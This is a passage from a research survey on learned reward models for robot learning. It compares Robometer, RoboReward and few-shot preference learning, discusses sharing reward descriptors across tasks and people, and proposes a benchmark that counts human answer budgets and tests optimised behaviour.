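*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than a million videos from 21 types of robot. The model learns to estimate progress at each moment and to pick which of two videos carries out the instruction better. A program makes these comparisons by pairing successes with failures, pairing videos of different tasks, or playing part of a video backwards. The test set has 976 new videos of six types of robot (counting human hands as one), and three of those types were absent from training.

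The models had to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The score below is the share of pairs they ranked correctly minus the share they ranked incorrectly, so 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model with a prompt and no robot training | 0.13 |
| Robot training without a pretrained vision-language model | 0.01 |
| Larger *RoboReward* model | 0.47 |
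| *Robometer*, progress only | 0.31 |
| *Robometer*, progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 |
| *Robometer*, complete | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order. In these tests, general pretraining and robot data both seem necessary, and comparisons help even when the training data contain no failed attempts. On a real robot arm, the complete model's rewards raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller *RoboReward* model, which often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

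Results are less favourable on a different benchmark. *D&A* (2026) describes a method that uses a vision-language model without extra training and separates describing a video from assessing it. On 54 new videos of 14 tasks, each with ten rewordings of the instruction, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.56 for *Robometer* and 0.43 for *RoboReward*. The benchmark is small and comes from the same paper as the winning method. But simply prompting the same underlying model scored about 0.44, which suggests that better general models may soon provide much of what specialised training does now. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also concerns rewording, which can change the reward for exactly the same robot motion.

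### Progress is not preference

These reward models are the best evidence for transfer between tasks, but they mostly measure whether the robot followed its instruction. The scale Lee and colleagues use is based on the final state, so both coffee-carrying motions from the first section deserve a 5 because both deliver the cup. Yet the laptop owner would usually choose the wide path, and the person worried about spills would usually choose the direct one.

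*Robometer* evaluates the whole motion, but its training gives every expert demonstration a final progress of 1, whatever its route. It also compares two videos using only eight frames from each, or roughly one frame every three seconds for a 20-second motion, so a brief lurch towards the laptop might not appear.

Putting the preference in the instruction, such as "bring me the coffee and stay away from the laptop", may solve part of the problem. This would work only for preferences the user can state and the model can detect, and the published success rates do not show whether it works. The hidden vectors might still contain distance and tilt. If so, a few comparisons from each person could be enough to find that person's weights, as with the shared reward features for text. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues fitted their models to individual people in this way.

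### One procedure, a new descriptor each time

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, let the descriptor change with the task. They used 10 earlier tasks to find a good starting point for a neural reward model, then adapted the entire network to comparisons from a new task. Training looks for the network weights ψ that minimise

Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

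where Dᵢ contains the comparisons for earlier task i, L is the error in predicting them, and α is the size of an update. The expression in brackets is the network after one update on task i. The method therefore rewards a starting point for how well it works after a little learning, even if it works badly before. Whenever new answers arrive, the algorithm returns to this starting point and adapts again using all the answers so far.

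They tested it on six new tasks for a simulated arm, such as closing windows and opening drawers. With one-twentieth of the comparisons, it generally matched PEBBLE, a strong method that learned each task from scratch. On one drawer task, it needed 1,250 comparisons instead of PEBBLE's 25,000.

The factor of 20 doesn't count the comparisons used to find the starting point. Hejna and Sadigh used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of the 10 earlier tasks, or 1.5 million altogether. If people had to supply all of these answers, saving 23,750 per new task would make up for them after about 63 tasks. In the experiment, a program calculated the answers from known rewards, so they took almost no effort to collect. The method therefore makes most sense for someone who already has rewards for many similar tasks.

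Four people also used the method. One expert taught four tasks, and three others familiar with robot learning taught one of these, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a hidden target. On that task, all four people got better results than with PEBBLE from 48 answers each. Performance began to drop once fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

Pretraining on earlier tasks can also hinder learning on a new one. PEBBLE made real progress on closing a door, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough. The pretrained model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of pretraining constraining the reward too much, and expect learning from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

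Newer methods use demonstrations to adapt to a task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) leaves the vision-language model unchanged and searches for an instruction that makes it recognise success in a few demonstrations. With ordinary instructions, the model could classify the task as successful as soon as the robot picked an object up, and miss real successes later. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns a new reward from a handful of demonstrations and aims to use it on variations of the task without more training. It criticises general-purpose reward models for needing hours of further training on each task. Liang and colleagues' robot experiments did not use further training, but it raised their model's ranking score from 0.44 to 0.80 on a set of robot failures and corrections.

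A procedure may have to revise its descriptor even within one task, as Ding and colleagues do when their search finds new behaviour.

### One descriptor for many people

Sharing a descriptor between people is easier than sharing one between tasks, because everybody is judging the same kind of behaviour. *SIRL*'s descriptor worked almost as well for a person whose similarity answers were not in its training data. Features learned from simulated users also helped to personalise text for real users.

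The savings from calibrated features also involved transfer, because Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measured them on ten simulated rewards that were not used in training. They compared the results with those of networks that had learned a shared descriptor from up to 50 other rewards. But all ten test rewards were weighted sums of the same three features, and context had the same effects in each. The new simulated people therefore differed only in their weights, whereas the 12 real participants also disagreed about how context should matter.

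A shared descriptor has to contain every feature that matters to any of its users, which makes it longer than any one of them needs. Suppose there are ten such features and each person cares about three. By our earlier counting estimate, finding all the weights of a ten-feature linear reward takes about 39 perfect answers, compared with nine for three features. If the learning method assumes that only three of the ten matter to each person, it needs about seven answers to identify the three and nine to find their weights, or 16 in total. Adding a feature that only a minority cares about therefore takes fairly few extra answers, provided the method assumes that most weights are zero. Without that feature, the descriptor is insufficient for that minority, however many answers they give.

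### A test that would measure progress

The studies above measure success in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. A better test would have four parts.

The researchers would test the method on new tasks and new people, and would freeze it before anyone chose the tasks or recruited the participants. Some tasks should need features that did not matter in training. Otherwise the test measures only whether the method can find new weights for the same features.

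A comparison of methods should count everything people provide, including the answers used to build the descriptor. If building a descriptor takes A answers, n preferences share it, and each preference then takes B more, the average is A/n + B answers per preference. A descriptor that takes 1,000 answers to build and 20 more per preference averages 70 if 20 preferences share it, the same as a method that needs 70 each time, but 220 if only five do. Time would be a fairer unit than answers, since some questions take much longer than others. Demonstrations, labels and lists of features should count too if people supplied them.

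**Pairs that differ only in an omitted feature.** Someone other than the method's designers would look for two motions that have nearly the same descriptor but differ visibly, for example in the tilt of a cup. A reward model built on the descriptor predicts that people will split almost evenly between them. If 15 of 20 people choose the same motion, the descriptor has probably lost something that matters to them, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. An even split would not prove that the descriptor is adequate, because half the people might consistently want the cup tilted and the other half want it level. Each person should therefore judge several such pairs, to show whether their choices are consistent.

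The test proposed here keeps the instruction the same and changes one aspect of the motion. *RoboReward* does almost the reverse to create its artificial failures, keeping the video the same and changing the instruction, which checks whether the model's output depends on the task.

**The quality of optimised behaviour.** A robot would then train on the learned reward, and people would compare its behaviour with that of a robot trained on rewards they give directly. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the trained robot's success, but they compared models at very different stages of training. The models of Tien and colleagues were all over 90% accurate and still produced terrible behaviour. Accuracy may therefore identify bad reward models without showing which accurate ones are safe to optimise. *CriticHack* (2026) is a newer attempt to evaluate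 visual rewards by optimising a robot's behaviour against them.

| Study | New tasks | New people | Full budget | Pairs with an omitted feature | Optimised behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes, new mazes | No people | No human answers | No | Yes |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Yes, six | Four | No, omits 1.5 million artificial answers | No | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, changes the instruction instead | Yes, two real tasks |
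| Liang and colleagues | Yes, and new robots | No | No | No | Yes, several real tasks |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | No, new rewards in familiar scenes | Ten simulated preferences | Partly, equal training queries for each method | No | No, accuracy on pairs of states |

None of these studies includes pairs built around an omitted feature. Tien and colleagues came closest when they left information about the food out of the inputs to a feeding robot's reward model and the robot spilled the food, but they knew in advance which feature was missing.

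The time required is probably one reason nobody has run the whole test. With 20 people, five tasks and 50 comparisons per person on each task, the answers would take about seven hours in total at five seconds each. Training a separate robot policy for each person and task would take 100 runs. At 45 minutes per run, as in one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, that would be 75 hours on a real arm for every method tested. A first version in simulation would take much less time, though real people should still give the answers.
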